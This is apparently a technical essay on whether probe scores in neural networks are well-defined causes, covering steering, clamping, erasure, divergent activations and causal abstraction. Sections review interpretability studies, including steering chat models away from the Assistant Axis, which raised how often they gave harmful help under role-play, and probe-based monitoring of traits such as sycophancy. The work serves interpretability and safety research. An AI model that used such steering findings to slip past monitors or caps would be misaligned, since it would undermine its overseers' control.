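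To make the choice explicit, Tsao and colleagues ask for a probability distribution over the components for each value of the total. They argue that every causal claim about an aggregate relies on such a distribution, usually implicitly. Component values drawn from it must produce the given total, and they must not depend on the components' usual causes. Without the second requirement, "setting" the total could just mean waiting for cases where it has the right value. Components with no effect could then appear to have one if they shared a cause with the outcome. Editing activations to reach a score of 4 avoids this problem, but selecting prompts that score 4 does not.

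Some studies vary the prompt and divide the change in the output by the change in the score. Economists do something similar with instrumental variables, outside factors that shift a treatment and affect the outcome only through it. Let δ be the change that a new wording makes to the activation. Translated into the notation for activations, the formula that Tsao and colleagues derive for this ratio is

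(c·δ) / (w·δ)

This ratio is the effect of the particular change that the wording makes. In the toy network it is 1 if the wording raises both numbers equally, 3 if it raises only h₁, and −1 if it raises only h₂. Reading it this way also requires that the wording affect the output only through this activation, which is unlikely in a model where later layers take input from many token positions.

### How close is close enough

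No probe on a real model will match the readout exactly, so the practical question is how much the realisations differ. For a linear readout, the answer depends on the angle between w and c. Scale both to length 1 and let their cosine similarity be q. An edit that moves the activation by 1 along w and by r in a perpendicular direction changes the output by an amount between

q − r√(1 − q²) and q + r√(1 − q²)

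With q = 0.9 and r = 1, the range is 0.46 to 1.34, so every such edit raises the output. With q = 0.3 and the same r, the range is −0.65 to 1.25, so an edit could raise or lower it. A researcher could accept the first score as a rough cause and reject the second. The range also widens with r, so a claim that the score is a cause has to include a limit on how far edits may move sideways.

The truth-probe experiments by Tiwari and colleagues fit the second pattern better. The larger shift in the score flipped fewer answers, which could not happen if the answers depended on the activation only through the score and responded steadily to it.

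To test for ambiguity, a researcher can produce several activations with the same score and compare the outputs. The test is stronger when the activations differ along perpendicular directions in which natural activations vary a lot, or to which the output is known to be sensitive. Adding random perpendicular vectors makes the test far too easy to pass, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions a random direction has a cosine similarity of only about 1/64 with any given direction. With q = 0.3, a perpendicular move of length 1 can change the output by as much as 0.95, but a random one would typically change it by only about 0.015, so the outputs would appear to agree almost perfectly.

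Two experiments on the same score may give different results because their interventions differ, even if setting the score has a single effect. Dong distinguishes impure interventions from an effect that is itself inconsistent. Suppose one group edits a truth score at a single token and another edits it at every token. The second edit can change the answer through the other tokens, so the groups should correct for the difference between their edits. But if different ways of setting the score to the same value at the single token have different effects, that correction won't help, and the group needs a different variable.

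### Whether only the components are causes

Rubenstein and colleagues conclude that anyone reasoning about the causes of heart disease has to consider LDL and HDL separately. A more radical position extends this to every derived variable, including those with determinate effects. It rests on the exclusion argument from the philosophy of mind, which concerns whether a mental state can cause behaviour if the state of the brain is already sufficient. Applied to a network, the argument is that the activation h and the later layers are sufficient to produce the output. Nobody can change the score s while keeping h the same, and given h, s makes no further difference. On this view, the score is therefore not a cause of the output.

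A technical version uses the philosopher James Woodward's definition of an ideal intervention. As Dong presents it, an ideal intervention on X breaks the influence of X's other causes, affects Y only through X, and is independent of Y's other causes. An intervention on a score seems unable to meet the second requirement, because every edit works by changing h and so appears to affect the output by a path that bypasses s.

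Woodward responds by amending the requirement for models that contain both a variable X and the lower-level variables that make it up, and Dong adopts the amendment. A path through those lower-level variables no longer counts as bypassing X. This is reasonable because the requirement was meant to rule out side effects, such as when a cholesterol drug also thins the blood. Changing h is not a side effect of changing s, because changing h is the only way to change s.

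The exclusion argument also rules out too much. The numbers in an activation are patterns of electric charge in a chip, and those patterns are also sufficient to produce the output. If a sufficient lower level meant that the higher level caused nothing, activations would not be causes either, and neither would LDL. A researcher who treats activations as causes therefore cannot reject scores on this ground alone.

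However, the reply permits interventions on a score but gives no way to choose among them. All three edits in the toy network count as interventions on s under the amended definition, and they give outputs of 8, 0 and 4. The case against treating s as a cause rests on this difference in outputs and doesn't need the exclusion argument.

In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Judea Pearl responds to critics who argued that BMI has no well-defined effect on mortality, since diet, exercise and surgery can all produce the same BMI with different results. He accepts that BMI is a coarse stand-in for obesity, which a vector of many factors would describe better. But he argues that the effect of that vector is well defined, even if nobody specifies how the factors came to have their values. For a network, the corresponding vector is the activation h. Setting all of h has one effect for a given prompt,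 however the researcher does it, but it doesn't follow that setting one number computed from h has a single effect too.

### When a score can replace its components

An intermediate view is that a derived variable is a cause when its effect is determinate. Woodward (2018) defends a version of this view in *Causal Complexity and Conditional Irrelevance*. He argues that a few upper-level variables can replace many lower-level ones that all matter for an outcome when, once interventions have fixed the upper-level values, further lower-level changes consistent with those values do not change the outcome. The lower-level variables are still causes, but they are irrelevant given the upper-level values. This is the general condition above, with the score as the upper level and the activation as the lower level.

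Woodward accepts upper-level relations that are correct to an acceptable approximation, and these relations hold only against a fixed background. He notes that the equations of fluid flow would fail if the electromagnetic forces that hold molecules together were different enough, even though people can use the equations without mentioning those forces. For a probe score, the background includes the later layers' weights. Further training can change the readout c without changing the probe direction w, so an effect that was determinate before fine-tuning may be ambiguous afterwards.

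Rubenstein and colleagues give a formal counterpart, which they call an *exact transformation*. It relates a detailed causal model to a simpler one. A function τ computes the simpler model's variables from the detailed ones, and a map ω pairs each permitted intervention i on the detailed model with an intervention ω(i) on the simpler one. The transformation is exact if, for every permitted i,

the distribution of τ(X) after i = the distribution of Y after ω(i)

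where X stands for the detailed variables and Y for the simple ones. It must not matter whether someone intervenes on the detailed model and then summarises the result, or summarises first and intervenes on the simple model. Every intervention on the simple model must also have at least one detailed counterpart. Finally, ω must preserve order: if one detailed intervention adds further settings to another, the same must be true of their simple versions.

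In the toy network, τ maps (h₁, h₂, y) to (s, y). Suppose the simple model allows interventions on s but not on y, which follows its own equation. If the permitted changes to the network keep h₁ and h₂ equal, the transformation is exact with the equation y = s. If (h₁, h₂) can be set to both (3, 1) and (2, 2), each setting has to correspond to setting s to 4. The simple model would then have to output both 8 and 4 after the same intervention, which is impossible. Total cholesterol fails for the same reason. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) says informally that merging several detailed variables into one makes sense only if they "work the same way" under the allowed interventions.

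Setting a score should rarely have a single effect by chance. Causal inference usually assumes that the independencies in a set of data follow from the shape of the causal graph and not from a coincidence between numbers. Spirtes and Scheines note that this assumption rules out determinate effects like the one in version B, where two risks both happen to be exactly 0.3, so they have to weaken it to allow for such cases. In a network with 4,096 activations, c is a multiple of w only if 4,095 separate equalities hold. That is implausible without a specific reason, for instance that a later neuron takes a weighted sum with the same weights as the probe, or that the researcher derived the probe from the readout.

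### Building the variable from its effects

Another approach is to define the variable by its effects. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) and *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) start from detailed states, such as the pixels of an image, and group them by what happens when someone imposes each one. Two states belong to the same causal class if imposing either leads to the same probabilities for the outcome. The class is a well-defined cause because all its members have the same effect. Each detailed state belongs to exactly one class, which can contain many other states. In an example from *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, the exact firing times of all the neurons in a brain area determine whether a 30 Hz rhythm is present, but many firing patterns produce the same rhythm.

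Imposing every possible state would be impractical, so *Visual Causal Feature Learning* also groups states by what tends to accompany them in ordinary data. Its *causal coarsening theorem* shows that, in almost all cases, states in the same observational class are also in the same causal class. The causal classes are usually coarser, because confounding can separate states with identical effects into different observational classes. A researcher could thus form the observational classes first and then test one member of each. The exceptions have measure zero, as *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020) notes, so a randomly drawn set of probabilities would have essentially no chance of being one.

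The theorem is of limited help with probe scores. An activation that no prompt produces has no observed outcome, so it has no observational class. In the toy network, no prompt produces (3, 1) or (1, 3), the states that expose the problem. Training also tends to create exact or nearly exact relations between a network's parts, so a result about randomly drawn probabilities is less reassuring here than elsewhere.

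The causal classes can also be uninformative. In the toy network they are the lines on which 3h₁ − h₂ is constant, so the variable they define is the output itself. That variable has a determinate effect, but saying that the output causes the output explains nothing. The method is more useful if the classes can be described independently of the output. For example, if a model's refusals depended only on whether an activation encodes a dangerous request, the class would explain something. A probe trained to detect dangerous requests could then measure it, though it might not measure it well.

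### Averaging over the realisations

An ambiguous variable can still have an average effect. VanderWeele (2020), in *Constructed measures and causal inference*, shows how to interpret the usual statistical estimate when a variable A has many versions K. For cholesterol, A is the total and K is the combination of HDL and LDL. Let Y be the outcome, Y_k the outcome that a person would have under version k, and C a set of background characteristics. Suppose that, among people with the same C, the version a person has is independent of the outcomes that person would have under each version. Comparing A = a with A = a* then gives

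Σ_c {E[Y | a, c] − E[Y | a*, c]} P(c) = Σ_{k,c} E[Y_k | c] P(k | a, c) P(c) − Σ_{k,c} E[Y_k | c] P(k | a*, c) P(c)

The left side is the difference a researcher would usually calculate after adjusting for C. The right side describes an imaginary randomised trial. In one arm, each person receives a version drawn at random from those that people with the same background and A = a actually have. In the other arm, the version is drawn in the same way from people with A = a*. The formula also assumes that A gives no further information about the outcome once K and C are known.

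In version A of the cholesterol example, 12% of people have a medium total through high HDL and 32% through high LDL. The average risk at a medium total is therefore (0.12 × 0.1 + 0.32 × 0.8) / 0.44, or about 0.61. A low total has only one version, with a risk of 0.4, so going from low to medium raises the risk by 0.21 on average. This is a correct answer to the question about the imaginary trial, but a poor guide for a doctor, since each available treatment either lowers the risk by 0.3 or raises it by 0.4.

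VanderWeele lists four limits to this approach. If the versions are unknown, it is hard to say precisely what the estimate means, and nobody could carry out the imaginary trial. The estimate's meaning also changes with the choice of C, because fixing some characteristics limits which versions are possible. Finally, it is hard to judge whether confounding is absent for versions that nobody has identified. He still thinks this may be the best formal interpretation available for many composite exposures, such as the index of social integration he discusses.

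The first two limits are much less serious in a network, because each version is an activation that the researcher can record. The researcher can also run the trial by collecting activations that natural prompts produce at the target score, drawing one at random, and substituting it for the original. The random draw also addresses much of the fourth limit, because it makes the inserted activation independent of the prompt that receives it.

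The third limit remains, because the mix of versions depends on the prompts. If every prompt in a collection gives the toy network h₁ = h₂, raising the score from 2 to 4 raises the output by 2 on average. If h₁ is always three times h₂, the output equals 2s and the same change adds 4. If h₂ is always three times h₁, the output is always zero, so the average effect is zero. Each figure is correct for its own collection, so a reported average effect is incomplete without a description of the prompts.

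*Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* (2025) identifies another problem with such averages. Comparing two values of a total can mix in incongruent comparisons, where one part falls even though the total rises. For example, an activation of (2, 0) has a score of 2 and one of (0, 4) has a score of 4. The difference between their outputs counts towards the effect of a higher score, even though the first number has fallen. If the individual activations are recorded, a researcher can check how the outputs at one score are spread. In the cholesterol example, people with a medium total would fall into two groups, with risks of 0.1 and 0.8, and nobody would have a risk near the average of 0.61.

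## Changing a probe score inside the model

Researchers mostly use a few standard edits to change a probe score. Each replaces the activation h with a new activation h′ so that the score s = w·h + b takes a new value.

### Ways to set a linear score

The simplest edit is *steering*, which adds the same vector to every activation. To raise the score by δ along the probe direction, a researcher computes

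h′ = h + δ w / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Everything perpendicular to w stays the same, and so do the differences in score between prompts.

*Clamping* gives every prompt the same score t:

h′ = h + (t − s) w / ‖w‖²

Clamping also leaves the activation's components perpendicular to w unchanged, but the size and sign of the change along w depend on each prompt's original score. Suppose a model refuses whenever the score is above zero, and two prompts score −3 and −1. Steering by +2 makes the model refuse only the second prompt, while clamping to 1 makes it refuse both. A *cap* is a one-sided clamp, which changes only scores beyond a threshold.

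*Erasing* the direction removes the activation's component along w:

h′ = h − (w·h) w / ‖w‖²

Erasing the probe direction w makes w·h′ zero, so it has the same effect as clamping the score to the bias b, which isn't always a neutral value. If w·h lies between 8 and 12 on natural prompts and b is −10, natural scores run from −2 to 2, but erasing gives every prompt a score of −10. Clamping to the average natural score avoids this.

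These edits all move the activation along w. On natural prompts, the numbers in an activation usually vary together, so prompts with a higher score also tend to differ in directions perpendicular to w. The average difference per unit of score is the *pattern*

p = Σw / (w·Σw)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, the table of variances and covariances of the activation's numbers. A researcher can raise the score by δ along the pattern with h′ = h + δp, because w·p = 1. This edit also moves whatever is linearly correlated with the score. It holds fixed the rest of the activation, h − sp, which is uncorrelated with the score.

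For a worked case, keep the earlier readout y = 3h₁ − h₂ but let the score be h₁ alone. Suppose h₁ and h₂ average zero, each have variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.9. Then w = (1, 0) and p = (1, 0.9). Starting from the activation (1, 1), where the score is 1 and the output is 2, the edits give:

| Edit | New activation | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| raise by 1 along w | (2, 1) | 2 | 5 |
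| raise by 1 along p | (2, 1.9) | 2 | 4.1 |
| erase along w | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| erase along p | (0, 0.1) | 0 | −0.1 |

Raising the score by 1 raises the output by 3 if we edit the activations along the probe weights, and by 2.1 if we edit them along the pattern. The first edit changes h₁ and holds h₂ fixed, while the second also changes h₂ as it usually changes with h₁. Both figures are correct, so the score has no single effect if the claim permits both edits.

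### Weights and patterns

Regressing the output on the score across natural prompts would also give a slope of 2.1. The two match for any linear readout c, because an edit along p changes the output by c·Σw / (w·Σw), which is the covariance of output and score divided by the variance of the score. Editing along the pattern therefore reproduces the observed association, regardless of what produced it.

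This is a serious weakness in a causal test. Suppose the later layers read only h₂, so that y = h₂. Raising the score by 1 along w correctly leaves the output unchanged, since the later layers don't read h₁. Raising it by 1 along p increases the output by 0.9. A researcher who tried only the second edit would wrongly attribute the effect of h₂ to the score.

Editing along the weights has a different weakness, which neuroscientists described before interpretability researchers encountered it. The simplest example in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) has two measurement channels. One records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the other only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the brain signal exactly, so the best classifier has weights (1, −1). The two weights are equal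 in magnitude, although the second channel contains none of the brain signal.

In another of their examples, two classes have average values of +1.5 and −1.5 in the first channel and the same average in the second. The noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, and the best linear classifier uses this by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first. Its output correlates with the class label at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second. The pattern for this classifier is proportional to (1, 0), which correctly shows that only the first channel's average differs between the classes. If these channels were numbers in an activation, steering along the classifier's weight vector w would mostly change the second number, whose average is the same in both classes.

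Haufe and colleagues prove that the pattern is unique if the rest of the data is required to be uncorrelated with the extracted signal. Weights and patterns point in the same direction if the channels are uncorrelated and equally variable, but channels in brain recordings are rarely uncorrelated. Neuroscientists still convert weights to patterns. For example, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* does this for decoders of magnetic brain recordings, because a decoder can give weight to sources that only help to cancel noise.

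Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, tested the difference in image networks. In one experiment they added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-cancer dataset, so that the network could learn it as a shortcut. They calculated the concept's true direction from pairs of images with and without it. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, and on all three datasets with artificial concepts, the pattern was closer to the true direction than a linear classifier's weights were. The classifier's weights were better at separating images with the concept from those without it.

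For a yes-or-no property, the pattern that Pahde and colleagues use is, up to a scale factor, the average activation with the property minus the average without it. This difference of means is a common steering vector, and the result gives a reason to prefer it for representing a concept. However, their true direction describes how a timestamp changes the activation, not whether the diagnosis depends on the timestamp. The weights w are good for reading a property, and the pattern p describes how activations vary with it, but both are computed without the readout c.

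### What erasing leaves behind

A model may use a property even if erasing it from the activations doesn't change the model's behavior. In the toy network, erasing h₁ along w sets it to zero but leaves h₂, which still has a correlation of 0.9 with the original score. A new probe trained on h₂ would recover 81% of the variance in the score, and a later layer could use h₂ in the same way.

Erasing along the pattern instead gives (0, h₂ − 0.9h₁). The result is uncorrelated with the original score, so no linear probe can recover any of that score. For a least-squares probe of a single property, this edit is the same as LEACE, an established erasure method. But it also removes the part of h₂ that varies with h₁. If the later layers read only h₂, the edit still changes the output, so erasing along p can make an unused property look important. Erasing along w can miss a property that the model does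 use.

Even LEACE removes only what a linear probe can find. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used bird photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird. They report that both simple projection and LEACE can leave information in the covariance of the activations, where a quadratic probe can recover it. A property can affect how widely activations spread, or which of their components vary together, without affecting their average.

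### Readable but not used

Since at least 2021, when Elazar and colleagues introduced *amnesic probing*, researchers have erased a property from a model's activations to test whether the model uses it. Marks and Tegmark later found that probes of similar accuracy can differ in their causal effects, as the birth-year probes for Llama-2-7B did.

Fel and colleagues train models to stop using a property they still encode. They distinguish *expression*, how much of a concept is present in a model's activations or outputs, from *reliance*, whether the answer would change if the concept changed. For example, a model that screens job applications may encode the applicant's gender, but its score should not depend on gender. During training, they add a penalty that grows with the square of the readout's response to changes along the concept's direction. In language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters,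 the penalty reduced sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), and newly fitted linear probes could still detect the concept afterwards. A probe can therefore work well on a model trained to rely less on the concept the probe detects.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in *latent reasoning models*. These models reason in several intermediate steps, called latent thoughts, by feeding their activations back in as input instead of writing out text. Earlier researchers had decoded apparently meaningful content from these thoughts. In a model called Coconut, the thoughts seemed to show a graph search that considered several paths at once and gradually settled on the right one. In another, CODI, they seemed to contain the intermediate results of arithmetic problems.

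Aswal and colleagues trained versions of Coconut and CODI from GPT-2 small, and a control that followed Coconut's training schedule but used learned filler tokens in place of the feedback. The control showed the same search pattern as Coconut, and its thoughts matched the intermediate arithmetic results more often than CODI's did. So these patterns were not evidence of the mechanism that earlier work had inferred from them.

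They then removed the thoughts when testing the models. The table gives accuracy in per cent with and without them, including a version of Coconut trained with its stages partly out of order:

| Model | Graph task, with | Graph task, without | Arithmetic, with | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, stages mixed | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
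| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| filler-token control | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

On the graph task, Coconut's thoughts contained a readable search, but removing them made almost no difference. On arithmetic, removing them lowered its accuracy by 28 percentage points. The same model can evidently depend on its thoughts much more for one task than for another, although each model here was trained separately for each task.

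In the version with mixed stages, the thoughts affected the answers but apparently did more harm than good, since the model did better at arithmetic without them. Aswal and colleagues tested their influence by running the model on a different problem and inserting the thoughts from the original one. This moved the output back towards the original answer more than inserting activations from any other position did.

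In a finer test, Aswal and colleagues found the directions to which the model's error was most sensitive and multiplied the thoughts' component in those directions by factors from 0 to 100. On arithmetic, a factor of 0, which erases the component, made every model worse, while erasing random directions had almost no effect. On the graph task, erasing made no difference, but large factors changed many of Coconut's answers, significantly more than random directions did. Aswal and colleagues conclude that the thoughts have a graded influence even where the model doesn't need them. The erasure result is stronger evidence about how the model normally works. Multiplying a component by 100 is likely to create an activation the model would never produce, so the changed answers are better evidence of what the later layers can respond to than of what they normally do. The models were also small, with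 only six thoughts each.

### The Assistant Axis

Some studies measure a projection in ordinary use and then change it directly. *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) uses directions for traits such as sycophancy both to monitor and to steer a model. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher et al., 2026) extends the method to the helpful assistant character that chat models adopt by default.

The study used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played 275 roles, such as a jester or a reviewer, and gave 1,200 answers per role. Another language model judged how fully each answer took on the role. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations over the answers that fully took it on. The Assistant Axis is the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the fully played roles. A high projection onto the axis therefore means that an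 activation resembles the default assistant's.

In simulated conversations, the projection stayed high while users asked for help with coding or other bounded tasks. It tended to fall when users disclosed emotional distress or pressed the model to reflect on how it works. Low projections predicted harmful or bizarre replies. These are correlations, and the conversation is an obvious common cause, since a distressed user could affect both the projection and the reply.

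Lu and colleagues then steered the models by adding a multiple of the axis to a middle layer at every token. They chose 50 roles close to the default assistant, such as a lawyer or a debugger. The models would normally play these roles while still identifying themselves as AI. Steering slightly away from the assistant made the models more likely to take on the role completely, and steering further away gave them a mystical or theatrical manner. The balance between these two effects varied by model. Larger changes in the score therefore altered the models' style as well as strengthening the effect of smaller changes.

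The default assistant's position may also matter. On the main component of variation between roles, which is closely related to the axis, the default assistant is only 3% of the way in from one end of the range. Steering away from the assistant moves the activation through values that other roles produce, at least along this component. Steering towards it soon moves the activation beyond the values of every role, and so produces less natural states than steering away does.

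The axis is a difference of means, like a pattern, but Lu and colleagues use it both to read the projection and to change it. If v is the axis and the score is v·h, adding v edits the activations along the score's weights. The score's pattern is proportional to Σv, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and it has the same direction as v only if v is a principal component. This is roughly true among the role averages, where the axis has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the main component at the middle layer. In ordinary chats, however, all the components that distinguish roles account for only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations, so steering may change quite different things from those that naturally change with the projection.

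The experiment closest to the observed correlation is Lu and colleagues' *activation capping*. It changes the activation only when the projection leaves its normal range, moving the projection back into that range. They report fewer harmful or bizarre replies, with no loss of capability. The cap acts in conversations where the projection has fallen without any steering, so this result supports the claim that restoring the projection is enough to prevent many of these replies. It doesn't show that the fall in the projection was the first thing to go wrong.

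In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) repeated the procedure for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. The cosine similarity between the English axis and those from the other languages ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Noise accounts for only part of these differences, since the axes from two separate runs in the same language had a similarity of 0.969 for English and 0.886 for Swahili.

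They also tested whether the difference affects behaviour, using harmful requests in nine languages and an instruction to play a harmful character. Without steering, the model gave clear help 51.1% of the time. Steering towards the assistant with a coefficient of +0.75 lowered this to 22.9%, and steering away with a coefficient of −0.50 raised it to 57.7%. Steering away along each language's own axis produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful help on average than steering away along the English axis. Steering towards the assistant along the own-language axis produced less harmful help than using the English axis at every strength, but the difference was statistically significant (1.8 points) at only one.

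The two ways of making the model less like the assistant had similar but not identical effects on this outcome. Some difference is expected even if only the own-language projection matters, because a step along the English axis moves that projection by the length of the step times the cosine between the two axes. For Swahili, that cosine is only slightly more than a third.

The cap transferred less well. Lu and colleagues had set its threshold at the 25th percentile of the projections in their English calibration data. Yoo and colleagues found that the model's average default activation was below this threshold in the other 30 languages. A cap calibrated on English would therefore shift the model's activations even when it was behaving normally in those languages, with the largest shifts in the languages with the least text on the web.

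Together, the two studies support the claim that moving activations along this vector at the chosen layers changes how readily these models take on other characters and, in Qwen3-32B, how often role-play instructions lead to harmful help. The claim that the model "is less of an assistant" in a low-scoring conversation is a further interpretation. The change in style under strong steering suggests that the projection measures more than how assistant-like the model is.

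### Edits outside the natural range

In the toy network with a correlation of 0.9, natural activations with h₁ = 3 have h₂ values around 2.7, with a standard deviation of about 0.44. Steering along w from (0, 0) to (3, 0) leaves h₂ at 0, about six standard deviations below its usual value for that score. The later layers were not trained to handle such a combination sensibly.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call activations outside the natural range *divergent*. They show that copying even one number from one natural activation into another can produce a divergent activation. Suppose the natural activations of a class fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from its centre. The same can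 happen with nearly any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes.

They also measured divergence in three common methods: adding a difference of means, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and swapping a learned subspace between inputs. In each case, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than natural activations were from each other. They note that this doesn't invalidate the methods, because some divergence is harmless.

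Some divergences from natural activations don't change a layer's output. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a matrix W, and the divergent part v satisfies Wv = 0, the result is the same as without v. Similarly, if later layers depend only on the sign of a number, changing it from 1 to 5 has no effect on them, even if 5 never occurs naturally alongside the rest of the activation. But a change that doesn't affect a layer's output can still mislead someone studying the separate contributions inside that layer, so whether a divergence is harmless also depends on the claim being made.

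The harmful kind activates what Grant and colleagues call a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural activations but affects the output after an edit. Their example has four activation values and three units, each of which outputs zero if its weighted sum is negative. The network assigns an input to class A if the units' outputs add up to more than zero. The two natural activations of class A, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), give totals of 0.25 and 0.5, which come entirely from the first two units. The two natural activations of class B, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), both give a total of zero.

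The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), with a total of 0.5, so the network now outputs class A. The steering vector has the predicted effect, but the whole 0.5 comes from the third unit, which the network never uses to recognise class A because it is inactive on all four natural activations.

Grant and colleagues add that the effect disappears if one first moves the edited activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations. This is weaker evidence than it seems. The nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the midpoint between the two class A activations, and it also has a total of zero. The midpoint of two natural activations need not be natural itself, so a failure there is little evidence of how the network recognises class A. The silent third unit is enough to support their claim.

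A hidden pathway can also affect behaviour only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, the last layer also receives a number from the context, and there is a third class, C. With natural activations, the network chooses class C only if this number is above 1. After the edit, it chooses class C when the number is above 0.75 and still chooses class A below that. An experimenter who tested the edit only in contexts below 0.75 would miss the problem. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how far edited activations diverge from natural ones and testing each edit in several contexts.

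They try to make edited activations resemble natural ones. For each edit, they collect natural activations that have the combination of values the edit is meant to produce, and average them. While learning which subspace to swap, they penalize both the distance between the edited activation and this average and any difference in direction. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, small penalties reduced divergence without making the edits less accurate at producing the intended outputs. On an artificial task with ten classes, training on a version of this penalty alone, instead of on the outputs, cut a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007. The resulting edits also worked better on classes left out of training.

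This lowers the risk from hidden pathways but, as Grant and colleagues acknowledge, does not eliminate it. The evidence that this improves edits on new cases comes only from simple artificial tasks. Grant and colleagues also have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

For a single probe score, if activations follow a joint normal distribution, the average natural activation with score t lies exactly on the line through the overall average in the direction of the pattern p. Edits towards that average stay close to the natural range, but they also change everything correlated with the score. Grant and colleagues can avoid some of these changes by averaging only over activations in which the other relevant variables have the right values. This requires knowing those variables and having such activations. In the toy network, almost no natural activation combines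 h₁ = 3 with h₂ = 0, so raising the score that far while holding h₂ fixed means leaving the natural range.

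## Testing a score as a variable in a simpler causal model

Steering and clamping test one score at a time and don't show what else the network does with the activation. In a more demanding test, the researcher writes a small but complete causal model of how the network might solve a task, with the score as one of its variables. The researcher then checks whether the small model and the network give the same output after matching interventions. If they always do, the small model is a *causal abstraction* of the network.

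### Matching a small model to a network

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines this relation through an *alignment*. An alignment sorts the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the small model, plus a leftover group that the small model ignores. It also gives each of the small model's variables a map that computes its value from the values in its group. The maps also translate interventions. If a researcher fixes every value in a group, the matching intervention sets the small model's variable to the value that the map computes from them. The small model is a causal abstraction of the network if the two agree after every intervention that the maps can translate, which makes it an exact transformation in Rubenstein and colleagues' sense.

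Take a network that adds three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃. One hypothesis is that it first computes S = x₁ + x₂ and then outputs S + x₃. Suppose its hidden layer holds two numbers,

h₁ = 0.8(x₁ + x₂) − 0.6x₃
h₂ = 0.6(x₁ + x₂) + 0.8x₃

and its output is 0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂, which always equals the sum. Neither hidden number equals x₁ + x₂, but the score s = 0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂ does. The perpendicular combination, −0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂, equals x₃.

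An *interchange intervention* runs the network on a base input but replaces part of the activation with the value it takes on a source input. In this example, the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 7). In the small model, S is 3 on the base and 9 on the source, so exchanging S should change the output from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, the base activation is (0.6, 4.2) and the source activation is (3, 11). Setting s to its source value and keeping the perpendicular combination at its base value gives (5.4, 7.8). The output is then 0.2 × 5.4 + 1.4 × 7.8 = 12, as predicted. Exchanging only h₁ would have given 6.48, and only h₂ 15.52.

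The test can separate two hypotheses only if they predict different outputs for the chosen inputs. A rival hypothesis is that the network computes x₂ + x₃ first and then adds x₁. For the same base and source, replacing x₂ + x₃ with its value from the source should give 1 + 12 = 13. With (4, 5, 6) as the source, both hypotheses predict 12, so an output of 12 would not help choose between them.

In this network, two inputs are enough to rule out the rival without any exchange. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce the same activation, but x₂ + x₃ is 5 for one and 4 for the other, so no map from the activation could recover that sum. Geiger and colleagues build their maps by running the network on each input and matching the group's values with the value of the small model's variable. The abstraction fails if two inputs give the same activation but need different values, and the map is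 undefined for any activation that no input produces.

A map can also merge many values into one. For a truth probe, a researcher might map every score above zero to "true". The small model then makes the same prediction for all those scores, so it matches the network only if the network responds to a score of 0.1 as it does to a score of 5.

### Learning which subspace to exchange

We know the right direction in the addition network because we wrote the equations. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns the direction in a trained network. The researcher picks a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions k, and starts from k random perpendicular directions. The researcher then uses the small model to compute the output that an exchange should produce for many pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, the search rotates both activations into the new coordinates, copies k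 coordinates from the source to the base, rotates back and runs the remaining layers. It adjusts the rotation to make the outputs match the small model's predictions as often as possible, while keeping the network's weights fixed.

The usual measure of success is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the proportion of exchanges after which the network and the small model give the same output. Geiger and colleagues treat it as one of a family of measures, each defined by a way to compare outputs, a probability distribution over interventions and a summary statistic. Interchange intervention accuracy requires identical outputs and takes the average. A researcher concerned with safety could take the worst case instead, because the average can be 95% even if the outputs never match on one rare kind of prompt.

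The distribution over interventions can also inflate the score. If the base and the source are the same input, the exchange changes nothing, and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task. A less obvious case is when two different inputs share the value of the variable being tested, because the unedited output is already correct.

Researchers can check every exchange in a small enough network. Geiger and colleagues built one by hand for a task with two pairs of shapes, where the correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Their small model has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for the second. With three shapes in four positions there are 81 inputs, which gives 81² exchanges with one source input and 81³ (531,441) with two. The network and the small model agreed on all of them. Networks trained on the same task have no recognisable structure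 in their weights, but an earlier experiment with DAS found a rotation under which the same small model fits.

### What an interchange test leaves untried

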